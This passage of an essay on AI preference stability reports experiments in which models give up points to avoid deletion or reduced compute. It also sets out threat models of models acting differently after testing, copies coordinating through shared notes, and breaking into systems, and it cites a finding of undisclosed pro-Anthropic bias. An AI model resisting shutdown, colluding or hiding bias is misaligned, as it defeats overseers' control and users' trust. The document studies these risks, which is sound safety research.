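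These studies suggest that preferences affect a model's behaviour most where the task leaves it room to choose. A reading test has correct answers, which developers have trained models extensively to find, while estimating giraffe spots or advising a donor leaves more freedom. So the claim that instability only makes models harder to describe is plausible for many routine tasks, but not for advice, forecasts and other work that people can't easily check.

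### Trading points against deletion

A model's preferences about its own future matter especially for safety, because a system that will give up other things to avoid shutdown may be hard to control. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested these preferences with a game in which the model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with the goal of getting as many points as possible. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, ranked from 0 (no penalty) to 10. Depending on the version, the penalty was shutdown, a risk of deletion, less computing power, restrictions on the model's capabilities, or more human oversight. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time.

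A model that weighs points against a cost should take the 3 points when the cost is low and stop taking them as it rises. The researchers asked eight models each question 50 times at every level of cost. They then looked for a large, statistically significant change that was either gradual or a single clean switch. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario met this standard:

| Model | Scenario | Pattern |
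|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Restricted capabilities | Gradual change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deletion | Sharp switch |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Deletion | Sharp switch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Deletion | Sharp switch |
| GPT-4o | Less computing power | Sharp switch |

No model met the criterion for shutdown or oversight. Seventeen combinations showed weak or irregular trade-offs, and 26 showed none. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack unified preferences.

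The count may understate how coherent the models are. Opus 4.1 never changed its choice in response to shutdown, restricted capabilities or less computing power, and the researchers classified each as no trade-off. But a model that always takes the most points is following its instructions, and its choices fit a utility function that gives those penalties little weight. A small dip between two neighbouring levels could also make a pattern count as irregular, just as one could make a curve fail Ajayi and colleagues' strict test.

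A model whose choices are irregular can still prefer to avoid shutdown. The curve fitted to Sonnet 4.5's choices implies the model would usually give up the third point once the shutdown cost rose above about 3 out of 10. Its behaviour was too uneven to count as a coherent trade-off, but someone trying to shut it down would care more about how often it avoided shutdown than about how smoothly that rate changed.

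The models might also have avoided deletion to earn points in later rounds. To test this, the researchers told them that the current round was the last. The results did not fit a pure strategy of maximising points, but no clear alternative emerged. Single answers in an imaginary game are also weak evidence about what a model would do if it could actually prevent its own deletion.

These results, like the change in how Sonnet 4.6 ranked a limit on AI against a human life, make it difficult to state a model's preferences about AI in one sentence. A statement about a single scenario can still be accurate. For example, "Opus 4.1 gives up a point to avoid any risk of deletion in this game" predicts the model's choices very well, but it is hard to know how far beyond the game it applies. This difficulty differs from the incomplete preferences that Thornley defends, since an agent could predictably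 leave two options unranked in every context.

### Which dangers need coherence across contexts

How much protection instability offers depends on what has to stay constant for the harm to occur:

| Danger | What has to stay constant |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes important files by mistake | Nothing |
| An outsider steers an agent with planted text | Nothing in the agent's own preferences |
| An agent breaks into other systems to finish its job | One goal for the length of the job |
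| Models tilt many people's decisions the same way | An average leaning across conversations, which can be weak |
| A model behaves well in tests so that it can act differently after release | One goal across testing and use |
| Copies of a model work together on a plan nobody assigned | One goal across all the copies |

Instability across contexts does most to prevent harms that require many sessions to pursue the same goal. Suppose a plan needs 20 separate sessions to work towards the same hidden goal, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 do is only about 12% (0.9²⁰). But instability offers no such protection when a single bad run can cause serious harm. A model that does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000 has about a 63% chance of doing it at least once in 1,000 runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

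Even for long plans, the protection is limited, because copies of a model can leave notes for one another, so their sessions may not be independent. Menon and colleagues' experiment shows how this might work: several models picked up a wrong goal just from reading another agent's history. Sensitivity to context would then help a goal spread, and the copies could cooperate on it even though none of them would have had it without the notes.

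A long plan also requires only one stable goal. Lichtenstein's student consistently wanted more money even though his prices and choices conflicted. A model might similarly rank countries, jokes and hotel rooms differently in every context and still favour one outcome in all of them. The experiments on reversals mostly measure how stable a model's preferences are on average, so they could easily miss a single preference that never changes.

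To look for a preference that holds across contexts, researchers could give a model unrelated jobs in separate sessions, each with a small opportunity to advance the same outcome, and check whether it takes the opportunity every time. Betley and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Claude models favoured Anthropic when estimating the chance that the AI bubble would burst, advising a user about a job offer, and grading answers labelled as coming from different companies' models. Many of the biases in the study were small, and an instruction to grade fairly removed the grading bias. Betley and colleagues do not claim that the models hold these values in every context, but the same leaning appeared in quite different tasks, and the models mostly did not tell the user about it.
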